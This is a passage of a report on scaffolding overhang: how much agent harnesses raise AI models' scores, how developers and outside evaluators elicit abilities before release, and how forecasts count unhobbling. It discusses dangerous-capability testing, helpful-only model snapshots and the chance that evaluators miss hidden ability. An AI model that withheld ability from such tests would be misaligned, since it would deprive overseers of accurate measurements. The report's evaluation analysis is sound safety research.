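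The harnesses also had different tools. The basic loop had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool, usually the one built into the model provider's service. Because the benchmark relies heavily on the web, any score difference between the basic loop and the other harnesses may reflect the quality of web access as well as the design of the loop.

The two elaborate harnesses had identical tools, and the gap between them was 1 point for Opus, 3 for Sonnet and 26 for Haiku. Haiku, the weakest Anthropic model, was therefore by far the most sensitive to the harness when tools were equal. It did worse with a separate planning phase than in the basic loop, perhaps because it wrote poor plans and then had to follow them. This comparison covers only one pair of harnesses, but it removes most of the support for the idea that Opus gained the most from better structure.

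Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to limit costs, although the registered plan had it on. A model that reasons before acting can plan without help from the harness, so a planner might add less with reasoning on.

### Whether stronger models gain less

Public leaderboards provide the simplest evidence that stronger models gain less from a better harness. Guo and colleagues collected scores on SWE-bench Verified and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But the Opus range combines Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

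Hu and colleagues matched the model versions and looked at how many points three other harnesses on the leaderboard added over mini-SWE-agent.

A smaller gain in points doesn't always mean that the harness helped less. Suppose a harness adds the same amount, 0.5, to every model's log-odds of success, ln(a/(1 − a)):

```
without the harness     with it     gain
        5%                 8%       3 points
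       50%                62%      12 points
       95%                97%       2 points
```

Gains are largest for models that solve about half the tasks, and small for those that solve almost none or almost all. The table below therefore gives each gain in points, with the gain in log-odds in brackets.

| Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain from SWE-agent | Gain from OpenHands | Gain from Tools |
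|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 (0.39) | 13.6 (0.57) | 10.4 (0.43) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 4.1 (0.18) | 5.5 (0.25) | 7.5 (0.35) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | – | – | 5.6 (0.27) |

The gains shrink on both scales, so the newer models got less from the larger harnesses on this benchmark. Different teams submitted these results, though, and may have put different amounts of work into each model.

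Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment, testing all 60 combinations of ten models, two harnesses and three kinds of task. Five of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen family and five were from DeepSeek. The harnesses were mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode.

The first kind of task was issue repair, tested on 300 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro. OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. That drop of 3.3 points is only ten tasks, so it is weak evidence by itself. With DeepSeek's models, however, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, and helped the middle ones more. With the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode scored 34.3% and mini-SWE-agent scored 33.7%, a difference of two tasks.

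The other two kinds of task, ProgramBench and GitTaskBench, were more open-ended. In GitTaskBench, a model has to use an existing code repository to complete a practical job. OpenCode helped the stronger models on these tasks but gave the weaker ones no consistent advantage. On the full ProgramBench set, it added 8.8 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, somewhat more than NanoHarness did.

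Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use a complex harness, and that a strong enough model can solve many tasks without one. The run records give some support for the first claim. On issue repair in OpenCode, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9 steps per task, compared with 36 for DeepSeek-V3, so it stopped long before it could have made much use of the tools. If both claims hold, the benefit of a harness would rise with model ability and then fall, and the fall would begin at a higher level of ability on harder tasks. This could explain why the best models gained little on issue repair but 7 to 9 points on ProgramBench.

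This explanation fits Starace's results less well. Opus 4.7 already scored 83% on the easier level in the basic loop, so it had less room to improve there. But on the harder level, its score rose from 55.8% to 83.7%, a gain of 1.4 in log-odds. The same gain on the easier level would have raised its score from 83% to 95%, but the best harness added less than a point. Limited room to improve therefore explains only part of the difference between the two levels. The unequal web tools may explain some of the rest, if the harder questions required more searching.

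Practice may also matter more than general ability. Developers have trained models heavily on issue repair for several years, while ProgramBench is new. If this is why the larger harness stopped helping with repairs, a stronger model could still gain a lot on a kind of task it has never practised. Hu and colleagues' data can't separate the effects of practice and ability, because the newer models in each family are both stronger and better practised. The open-ended tests in the ten-model comparison were also small (70 and 54 tasks), and all the models ran with reasoning off, as in Starace's study.

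*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that stronger models will still need good harnesses because the harness controls the feedback loop. In this account, the model receives only what the harness puts in its input, so it finds out about an error only if the harness reports it. A better model will make fewer errors, but it still can't respond to information the harness leaves out.

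This argument is strongest where a harness discards information. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points lower in a harness that deleted its private reasoning, and a more capable model could not have recovered the deleted text either. The argument is weaker for planning and checking, because even mini-SWE-agent returns error messages to the model, and a well-trained model can run the tests and correct its mistakes with only a command line.

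### The quality of the baseline

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they used as the weaker harness. At one extreme, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) used no harness as its baseline. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% across several benchmarks when it answered in a single call. With harnesses that other models had written for it, it averaged 76.3% over 57 runs, and every run beat the single call. Some of these harnesses did part of the reasoning in ordinary code. On BigToM, a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, the questions follow a pattern that a program can exploit, so the harness supplied some of the ability.

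Zhang and colleagues compared a deliberately poor harness with two better ones. The poor harness had no compaction, no retries after a failed tool call and no checks. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in each harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Going from the worst harness to the best added 8.5 to 13 points, while the three models differed by 2.5 to 5 points within any one harness. They calculated that the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

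Dan and colleagues found almost the reverse, with the model accounting for about nine times as much variance as the harness. Both results can be correct because such ratios depend on the sample, as in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis of HAL. Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores and harnesses of very different quality, whereas Dan and colleagues chose three working harnesses and included one model that was clearly weaker than the others.

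The table lists the comparisons roughly in order of how poor the weaker harness was.

| Comparison | Weaker harness | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| *AI4AI at Test-Time* | None, only a single call | 27.5 points on average |
| HAL, *SWE-bench Verified Mini* | A generalist harness in which some models barely worked | 34 points for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
| Starace, Opus 4.7 | A basic loop with different web tools | 14 to 28 points |
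| Zhang and colleagues | A loop without retries, checks or compaction | 8.5 to 13 points |
| Vats and Golev | A working open-source harness | 0 to 8 points |
| Dan and colleagues | A working open-source harness | 0.9 to 7.5 points |
| METR, 2026 | The harness METR already used for each model | No significant difference |

Gaps above 20 points mostly appear where the weaker harness was missing, faulty or lacking a useful tool. Where both harnesses worked properly, the gap was usually below 10 points. Because overhang is measured from the best harness available at release, the lower rows are the better guide to its size on tasks like these. The tasks and models differ from row to row, so this is not a controlled comparison.

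### Memory, token budgets and training

Tasks that need a long memory are the main exception. Fan and colleagues' compaction methods helped a lot when the context window was small and very little when it was large. Dan and colleagues gave their models windows of a million tokens, so few of their runs can have lost any history, and managing it better would have helped little. But in ARC-AGI-3, where a game can take hundreds of moves, keeping the history made a large difference even for GPT-6 Astra. Long tasks don't guarantee a large gap, though. Claude Code and Codex gave no clear advantage on the long tasks in METR's suite.

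Differences in token budgets explain less of the disagreement over scores. METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 with almost no effect. In Starace's study, the basic loop usually scored lower than the other two harnesses, even though it made about 22 tool calls per question on the harder level and they made 9 and 6. Spending may explain some of the gaps on HAL, where Sonnet 4.5 cost $506 in SWE-agent and $128 in the generalist harness. It can't explain all of them, because the o3 run that solved nothing cost about $100 more than the one that scored 46%.

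Developers can train a model in the harness they sell, and the effect of this is the hardest to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite xAI's Grok 4, which scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% in xAI's own harness. Training in that harness could explain the gap, but the harness may also have been better for any model. METR's results are evidence against a large effect, since Claude Code and Codex gave no advantage to models from the companies that built them.

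GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher on the corrected CORE-Bench with Codex than with CORE-Agent. Most of that gap reflects some problem between GPT-5.4 and CORE-Agent rather than special training for Codex, because the model also did far better in OpenCode, which OpenAI did not build. Codex led OpenCode by only four tasks out of 39. A direct test of the effect of training would compare two versions of a model that differed only in whether the developer had trained it with the harness, and none of these studies did that.

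The quality of the baseline probably explains most of the spread, and memory probably explains most of the large gaps that remain among the strongest models. Weaker models can also have large gaps between two working harnesses, as Haiku 4.5 did on GAIA and Inkling did on the hard programming tasks. The exact share due to each cause is unknown because no study varied all of them together and most benchmarks have results from very few harnesses.

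Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed HAL and a second collection of benchmarks to estimate how serious this shortage is. They calculated how well a ranking of models in one harness carries over to another, on a scale where 1 means perfectly. The result ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks. HAL has only two or three harnesses for each benchmark, so even an unlimited number of extra tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by no more than about 0.10.

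## How much of a model's agent ability developers find before release

Scaffolding overhang is measured from the best harness available on the day a model comes out, so its size depends partly on how hard the developer searched for a good one. In 2023, the first popular agent harness for GPT-4 came from a game designer, not from OpenAI. Developers now search much harder. They probably find most of the ability a harness can add for ordinary programming, but there is less reason to think they do for dangerous, rare or messy tasks.

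### Harnesses developed with the model

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own coding harnesses and develop them alongside their models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated its Codex harness to speed up computer use. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI credits the 1.9-fold speed-up to the new model and the updated harness together, so it is unclear how much Sol would gain from the harness alone.

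Users may have to update their harnesses too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi quotes advice that prompts and skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, and that removing them may improve results. A company that keeps its old harness may therefore get less from a new model than the developer did before release.

Developers also keep building on their models after release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks that developers publish at launch. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Their launch shows that OpenAI was still finding new ways to run the model almost four weeks after its release. OpenAI describes dots as built on existing abilities, and their launch doesn't prove that they can do anything Astra couldn't already do in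 Codex.

Developers sometimes sell a stronger setup without testing it separately. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on GPT-5's Pro setting, which used extra computation in parallel, because it judged the results from the ordinary setting to be a strong enough guide. The system card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version either, which Liam Price used to solve an open Erdős problem.

### Dangerous-capability tests in recent system cards

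Commercial harnesses are built for work that customers pay for, so a developer has to run separate tests to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such tests in detail. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 is on general sale with safeguards that block some requests about biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users.

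Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. If it had tested Fable 5.1, the safeguards would have passed most of the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the score would have reflected that model's ability.

For much of the biology testing, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, an earlier snapshot of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to discuss a virus will score low however much it knows. The experts who tried to plan attacks with this version also had web search, research tools and extended reasoning. Even so, the helpful-only model sometimes refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that some of its scientific weaknesses were worse than the final model's. Removing the refusals may therefore reduce a model's ability somewhat, which would be another reason, besides the harness, to treat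 these results as a lower bound.

Anthropic ran its automated tests of more advanced biology on the final version. The table shows how many attempts Mythos 5.1 got in these tests and one of the hacking tests, and the limits on each attempt.

| Test | Attempts | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Designing RNA sequences | 8 | 2 hours of tool use, 1 million tokens |
| The same task, with reports of eight earlier attempts | 8 | 24 hours of tool use, 2 million tokens |
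| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | 8 in each of five conditions | 24 hours of tool use, 2 million tokens |
| Exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 5 per flaw in each of two conditions | 300 turns |

The token limits in the biology tests are low compared with the 32 million that METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks. METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, though, so the difference alone doesn't show that the limits held the model back. But on the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when it had more time and tokens and could read the reports an earlier Claude model had written. Anthropic provided the reports and raised the budget at the same time, so we can't tell which helped, but either way the weights could do more than the standard test showed.

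The hacking test checks the effect of the harness directly by running the model under two conditions. In one, the model makes a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the harness prompts it to keep trying if it gives up before fully succeeding or reaching the turn limit. Comparing the two shows how many failures came from stopping too soon. Without the extra prompt, Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.8 of the 16 flags, which mark stages of an attack.

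Small changes to a test's software can also affect comparisons between models. Anthropic updated its version of a virology test to support the reasoning settings of newer models. With the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new software, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, so their order reversed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which is reasonable for gaps of 3 or 4 points, but it means the test can't be used to rank models this close together.

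Readers also depend on the developer to state the budget correctly. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the stated token budget of one test from 1 million to unlimited.

Anthropic gives a mixed account of how well it elicited Mythos 5.1's abilities. Better harnesses and prompts partly fixed the model's poor planning and calibration in biology, but gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort. That is some evidence that a better harness would not have changed Anthropic's conclusion that the model can't replace a rare expert in weapons development. But Anthropic also says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of it. Staff scientists in the tests needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers.

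Anthropic has stopped running its older automated tests of AI research ability because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. It relies mainly on its employees' experience of using the model before release. Daily use by skilled engineers may well draw out more of a model's ability than a fixed test does, at least for the kinds of work those engineers do.

Tests of influence operations show how elicitation can matter more as models improve. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run such an operation by itself. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people. A moderate improvement from a better harness would not have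 mattered for Opus 5 but could decide how Mythos 5.1 is classified.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra Critical for hacking because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", a condition that includes the harness. OpenAI's threshold requires the model to do this without human intervention, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a high-level goal. Once a model has met a threshold in one harness, developers don't need a better one to justify the rating. The difficult cases are models just below a threshold, such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic places in the lower of its two hacking tiers but describes as getting closer to the upper one.

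### What outside testers get

Independent testers usually have less time and information than the developer, and their first results can be misleading. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, the model scored well below the older GPT-4o in METR's existing harness. METR had built that harness for models that worked differently from o1-preview, which was one of the first trained to reason at length before answering. After METR spent four days adapting the harness, o1-preview matched the best public model. The test does not show how much more ability a longer effort would have found.

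A year later, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own harness. It also tried the Codex harness and a simple loop with compaction. Both seemed to do worse, and with Codex the estimate fell below one hour. METR could not run all three on exactly the same tasks, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Codex, the harness sold with the model, was not the best one for this test. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different way of working.

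METR also relied on written assurances from OpenAI. Those that bear on elicitation were:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed any relevant abilities.
- It had shared any technique or internal tool that it knew would drastically improve performance.
- It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.
- The abilities METR had measured fitted the trend that OpenAI expected from the growth in training compute.

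METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Without them, it could not have known whether OpenAI had a much better harness in-house. But the second assurance covers only drastic improvements, so OpenAI could have withheld several smaller ones that together made a large difference. It also covers only improvements OpenAI knew about at the time, not ones discovered later.

The schedule left little time for harness work. METR received its first version of the model on 4 November 2025 and a second, which OpenAI later confirmed as final, on 7 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and said it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report two days later. METR collected all its results after the warning, except those it says came from the early version. Two days was too short for another four-day effort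 like the one for o1-preview, though METR had less need for one because it had already tested GPT-5, a similar model.

For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access, could see the model's reasoning, and ran three of its own tests. Its assessment relied more on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR learned much more this way than it could have on its own in ten days, but Anthropic did most of the elicitation behind the assessment.

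According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when outside testers without special access ran Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, the switch happened automatically and appeared only in a separate log entry, so a tester who missed that entry would have recorded Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's. Some testers also held back their private questions because Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days.

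Evaluators also have limited time to tune harnesses for models that are already public. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and less on the others.

### How far academic tests lag behind

Most published tests of AI models come from academics who study one profession or subject, and their testing conditions are much further from the best available than METR's. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used a language model to extract the details of each paper, and had the full text of 4,766.

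They scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, they measured how far the best model it tested scored below the best model the public could use at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers published in early 2026.

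The estimated size of the gap depends on assumed test dates. Fewer than a fifth of the papers with full text gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed one 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median was 3.52. These papers may be more careful than average, but their result suggests that a typical gap of around 10 points is too high. The finding that the gap is growing is more secure, because it held for every delay they tried. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf and colleagues, 2026) also found a growing gap, using a simpler measure. In medical papers, the average time between a model's release and the study's publication rose from about 4 months to 18.

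These gaps come from testing old or cheap models, so they don't measure overhang. Most of the evidence about harnesses concerns settings that the papers don't report. Among papers with full text, 21.2% of those that tested a model capable of reasoning stated whether reasoning was on, and 5.6% of those that tested a model capable of using tools stated whether it had tools. About 1% reported every setting that applied.

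Several modest losses can add up to a large one. If a test falls short in nine independent ways and each keeps 90% of the model's performance, then what remains is

```
0.9^9 ≈ 0.39
```

or 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor work through an example on SWE-bench Verified in which nine downgrades reduce a score of 80.8% to 9.9%. This is an illustration, not a measurement. They estimated six of the nine steps from other results, and the three they took directly from the benchmark also involve a change of model.

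They did not rerun any studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model or a better harness. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier, but found no such pattern. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, which is a clearer problem. A reader may come away believing that "AI" cannot do a task when the study showed only that GPT-4o could not do it in a single prompt.

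### Whether the gap has shrunk since GPT-4

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much ability developers still miss. Those who think the overhang is large point out that when GPT-3 came out in 2020, nobody knew most of what people would later do with it. Users found better prompts, tools and harnesses over the following years, while developers worked mostly on the next model instead of finding out what the current one could do. In their view, the fact that nobody can name a missing technique today is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody in 2020 could have named the ones found later. If they are right, safety rules that depend on a model's measured ability would take effect too late.

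The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning now brings out much of a model's agent ability before release. The model attempts a task many times, and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. The model learns to plan, use tools and check its work to the extent that these habits help. If a simple change of approach would raise its success rate at the same inference cost, the model will often learn it during training. The gap between what a developer measures and what users later achieve should therefore have shrunk since GPT-4, or at least not grown.

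For ordinary software tasks, the evidence mostly favours the second view. In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's training improved GPT-4 more than METR's harness work did. The strongest recent models also gain fairly little from a larger harness when they repair code. METR found Mythos 5.1 especially strong on tasks with a clear measure of success and plentiful feedback, where reinforcement learning works best. The model was still below expert level on tasks that needed more judgement.

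Reinforcement learning doesn't find all of a model's ability, however, even where a program can check the result. Later harnesses brought large gains for GPT-5.5 on the ARC-AGI-3 games and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard proofs. Each harness gave the model something it couldn't easily provide for itself in a single run. One gave it an exact record too large for its context window, and the other gave it a fresh look at a doubtful step.

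One way to settle the dispute would be to give the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago today's best harnesses and see whether they match current models. The few available comparisons suggest they usually would not. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than half as high as the newer Fable 5 when both had a searchable log, although Fable 5 was allowed more actions. A better harness may let an old model match a new one in a poor harness, but the new model can generally use the better harness too. Very large amounts of inference compute might do more. One rough guess in the debate is that they could provide the abilities of future models 6 to 12 months early, but would be too expensive for most uses.

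Messy tasks are harder to judge, because no program can easily score them and developers have trained less on them. METR observed that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. After Claude ran a small shop in an experiment, Anthropic blamed many of Claude's mistakes on a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools, and expected a better harness to fix them. Anthropic had probably worked far more on Claude Code, which earns money, than on the shop's harness.

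Those who think the overhang is small limit this uncertainty by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model could do messy work as well as it does the tasks it trained on. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that would mean completing half of all messy tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes. If that level of ability would be safe, the hidden gap can't be dangerous. The assumption is deliberately generous to the model, but the method still needs a sound measurement on the trained tasks and a good way to match them with messy ones. Critics add that methods that work on today's models may slowly stop working on more capable ones. Testers could then miss more and more ability even if the model hides nothing on purpose, and they might see no sign of it.

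Developers may deliberately avoid training a model on dangerous tasks, unlike programming or ordinary messy work. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi attributes the model's relative weakness in biology and offensive hacking partly to Anthropic's decision to leave out relevant training. This may make the model safer, but it also removes the main reason to expect developers to find most of a model's ability before release, since training can't have drawn out abilities they chose not to practise. Competition gives companies little reason to look for these abilities, because finding a better harness for designing pathogens is a reason to delay a product, whereas a better coding harness can be sold. Developers do pay experts to look, but those experts have weeks and a limited number of attempts, while programmers test Claude Code and Codex every day.

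## Unhobbling and harness gains in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters can extrapolate from release-day scores and ignore later harness work if developers find nearly all of a model's agent ability before release. If developers miss a lot, forecasters have to add the gains from later harness work, and there is no settled way to estimate them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who coined the term "unhobbling", made the best-known forecast that relies on such gains.

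### Counting orders of magnitude

*I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in Aschenbrenner's June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A threefold increase is about half an order of magnitude. Training compute had been growing by about that much each year, and so had algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less compute a developer needs for the same result. Aschenbrenner adds the two and extends the trend to the end of 2027.

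| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total, in orders of magnitude | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, with a best guess of about 5 |
| Unhobbling, not in the total | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

He considers the gains from unhobbling huge, roughly as large as those from training compute or efficiency. He left them out of his main graph because he found them hard to put on the same scale. Much of his argument still depends on them, because from the five orders of magnitude alone he would predict only a much smarter chatbot, and he expects it to work like an employee because of unhobbling.

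His list mixes things that only a developer can do with things that anyone can do to a released model:

| What he counts as unhobbling | His evidence | Does it need training? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | People rated a small model with it as highly as one over 100 times larger without it | Yes |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Worth over 10 times the compute on mathematics and reasoning | No, a prompt is enough |
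| Scaffolding | GPT-4 went from about 2% to between 14% and 23% on SWE-bench | No |
| Tools | ChatGPT could browse the web and run code | No, though training helps a model use them |
| Longer context windows | From 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes |
| Better training after release | GPT-4 went from about 50% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark | Yes |

He expected three more to follow. Models would learn about a particular employer the way a new recruit does, think about a problem for far longer, and operate a computer as a person would. All three depend on both the harness and the model, since a harness can supply the company's documents or a mouse and keyboard, but the model has to be able to use them.

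Only the forms of unhobbling that need no training can produce scaffolding overhang, and they may account for the smaller part of the gains. Aschenbrenner cites METR's tests, in which the same underlying GPT-4 went from completing 5% of tasks to nearly 40%, but most of that rise came from OpenAI's training, not METR's harness.

### The remote worker in late 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 unhobbling would produce something like a "drop-in remote worker", which would join a company, read its documents, message colleagues and work on a project alone for weeks. He allowed that he could be far off in either direction, since unhobbling might stall and leave people with "merely expert chatbots", or a simple fix might bring such a worker sooner.

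With a year left, several parts of the prediction have come true. Models now reason at length before they answer, GPT-6 Astra can operate a computer through its screen, and OpenAI sells always-on agents that run on Astra. Models can also do much of the work professionals do, at least when somebody specifies it well. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), expert judges compared work by GPT-5.2 Thinking with work by professionals in 44 occupations. The model won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons and won 49.8% outright.

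However, those were separate assignments with clear instructions, and a remote worker also has to find out what needs doing. METR observed that agents that program well can still fail badly at messy practical jobs. The description fits today's coding agents fairly well, but agents doing general office work much less well.

The parts that came true are weak evidence about overhang, because most of them arrived in new models. Aschenbrenner thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to get a model to plan and correct itself over millions of tokens. In the board game Hex, 1.2 extra orders of magnitude of inference compute had replaced one order of magnitude of training compute. By analogy, he suggested that four orders of magnitude more thinking might be worth three more of training compute, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Developers later improved new models by training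 them to reason for longer, but this did not improve the original GPT-4.

### Objections to the category

Aschenbrenner concedes that unhobbling is hard to quantify. Some critics argue that an order of magnitude of unhobbling isn't a real unit, because nobody can measure unhobbling the way they can count a computer's operations. The compute-equivalent gain was meant to supply such a unit, but its values range from about 1 to over a million depending on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a similar problem with estimates of software progress in general. None of them fully captures improvements made after the initial training, because developers publish too little about the compute they spend on these improvements.

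A forecaster can also count the same improvement twice. Aschenbrenner illustrates algorithmic efficiency with the price of scoring about 50% on a mathematics benchmark, which fell almost a thousandfold in under two years. He illustrates unhobbling with GPT-4's rise from 50% to 72% on the same benchmark. But better training after release could also get a small, cheap model to 50%. That would lower the price, so the same improvement would count as both unhobbling and algorithmic efficiency.

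The risk is larger with newer estimates, which have absorbed more of what he calls unhobbling:

| Estimate of yearly software progress | What it covers | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, as MIRI cites them | Initial training, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 | 0.5 |
| Epoch AI | All training | About 10 (range 2 to 50) | 1 (0.3 to 1.7) |
| MIRI | All training, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 1.2 to 1.8 |

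MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model has fallen. The differences between the rows don't isolate the effect of later training, because the periods and methods also differ. But a forecaster who starts from 10 or more and adds a separate allowance for training on human feedback or for longer reasoning will count those gains twice. Pure harness work is easier to separate because it uses no training compute, though a benchmark score may still partly reflect a good harness.

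The third objection, from a reply on the forum LessWrong, is that unhobbling and larger models are complements. Aschenbrenner treats them as substitutes, so that either one raises what users can do even if the other stands still. The reply argues that each new level of training creates abilities that the old methods can't bring out. Nobody would have put much effort into getting GPT-2 to operate a computer, because it was too weak. Once a model is strong enough, its new ability stays hidden until somebody builds the software and training for it. Meanwhile, scores on benchmarks for easier tasks are already near their maximum, so the larger model looks disappointing. The reply calls this an "unhobbling overhang".

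In late 2024, AI companies reported diminishing returns from larger training runs while investing in reasoning and computer use. If unhobbling is a substitute for larger training runs, the companies were looking for a new source of progress to replace a failing one, but if it is a complement, the returns looked poor only because the unhobbling was unfinished.

Many of these gains may also be possible only once. A developer can give a text-only model its first web browser, or train it to reason step by step, but can't repeat the improvement the next year. Part of the progress since 2022 may therefore have come from fixing obvious omissions, in which case a forecaster who assumes the same pace will continue will predict too much progress.

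The evidence on harnesses supports both ideas in part. On issue repair, harness gains look like a catch-up that is nearly complete, since recent models do well with a hundred lines of code around them. But Hu and colleagues found that a fuller harness helped stronger models more on rebuilding whole programs, as one would expect if models and harnesses are complements. On ARC-AGI-3, models then needed exact records of long games, a need that earlier benchmarks had hardly tested. Harness gains seem to run out on each kind of task and start again on the next. The future rate of these gains therefore depends on how often models become able to attempt something new, which a trend in compute doesn't predict.

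### An estimate of one order of magnitude a year

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the rate of these gains. They did the work for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of AI models. They wanted to know how much a leaked or openly released model would improve over the years, so they included fine-tuning as well as harness work.

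They began with compute-equivalent gains, mostly from Davidson and colleagues' survey, and reduced each to a guess for an average task. A web-browsing method with a gain of about 20 on answering questions became 8, for example, because it seemed to help with about two of five important kinds of task. Within each class of technique, they multiplied the gains together but shrank the smaller ones to allow for overlap. To combine the five classes, they ranked them from the largest gain, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before:

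```
total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

October 2023:
fine-tuning data 169, choosing solutions 161, prompting 45,
scaffolding 44, tools 16

total gain ≈ 45,000
```

Simply multiplying the five gains would give about 860 million, so the result depends almost entirely on how much the classes overlap. The base exponent of 0.6 is a guess. The table shows the formula's results for October 2023 with other exponents that Lifland and colleagues consider defensible, and the growth rate they report for each.

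| Base exponent | Total gain by October 2023 | Growth in orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 1,200 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | About 5,700 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | About 45,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | About 2.4 million | 1.6 |

The forecasters tell readers not to take their central figure of one order of magnitude a year too seriously. The scaffolding part is especially fragile. Its running total rose from 2 to 7 between July 2022 and March 2023, then jumped to 44 with a single method, the LATS tree search. The forecasters had limited the forecast to techniques that use at most 100 times the normal inference compute, but they estimate that LATS uses about 160 times.

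The trend can't continue for long on fixed weights either. Lifland and colleagues suggest that no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so GPT-2's total gain on that task must be below four orders of magnitude. A model gaining one order of magnitude a year would reach such a limit in less than four years. Their formula's central estimate of the total gain on the average task is already above four orders of magnitude, which suggests that the real overlap is greater than they assumed or that gains found on different models don't add up on a single model.

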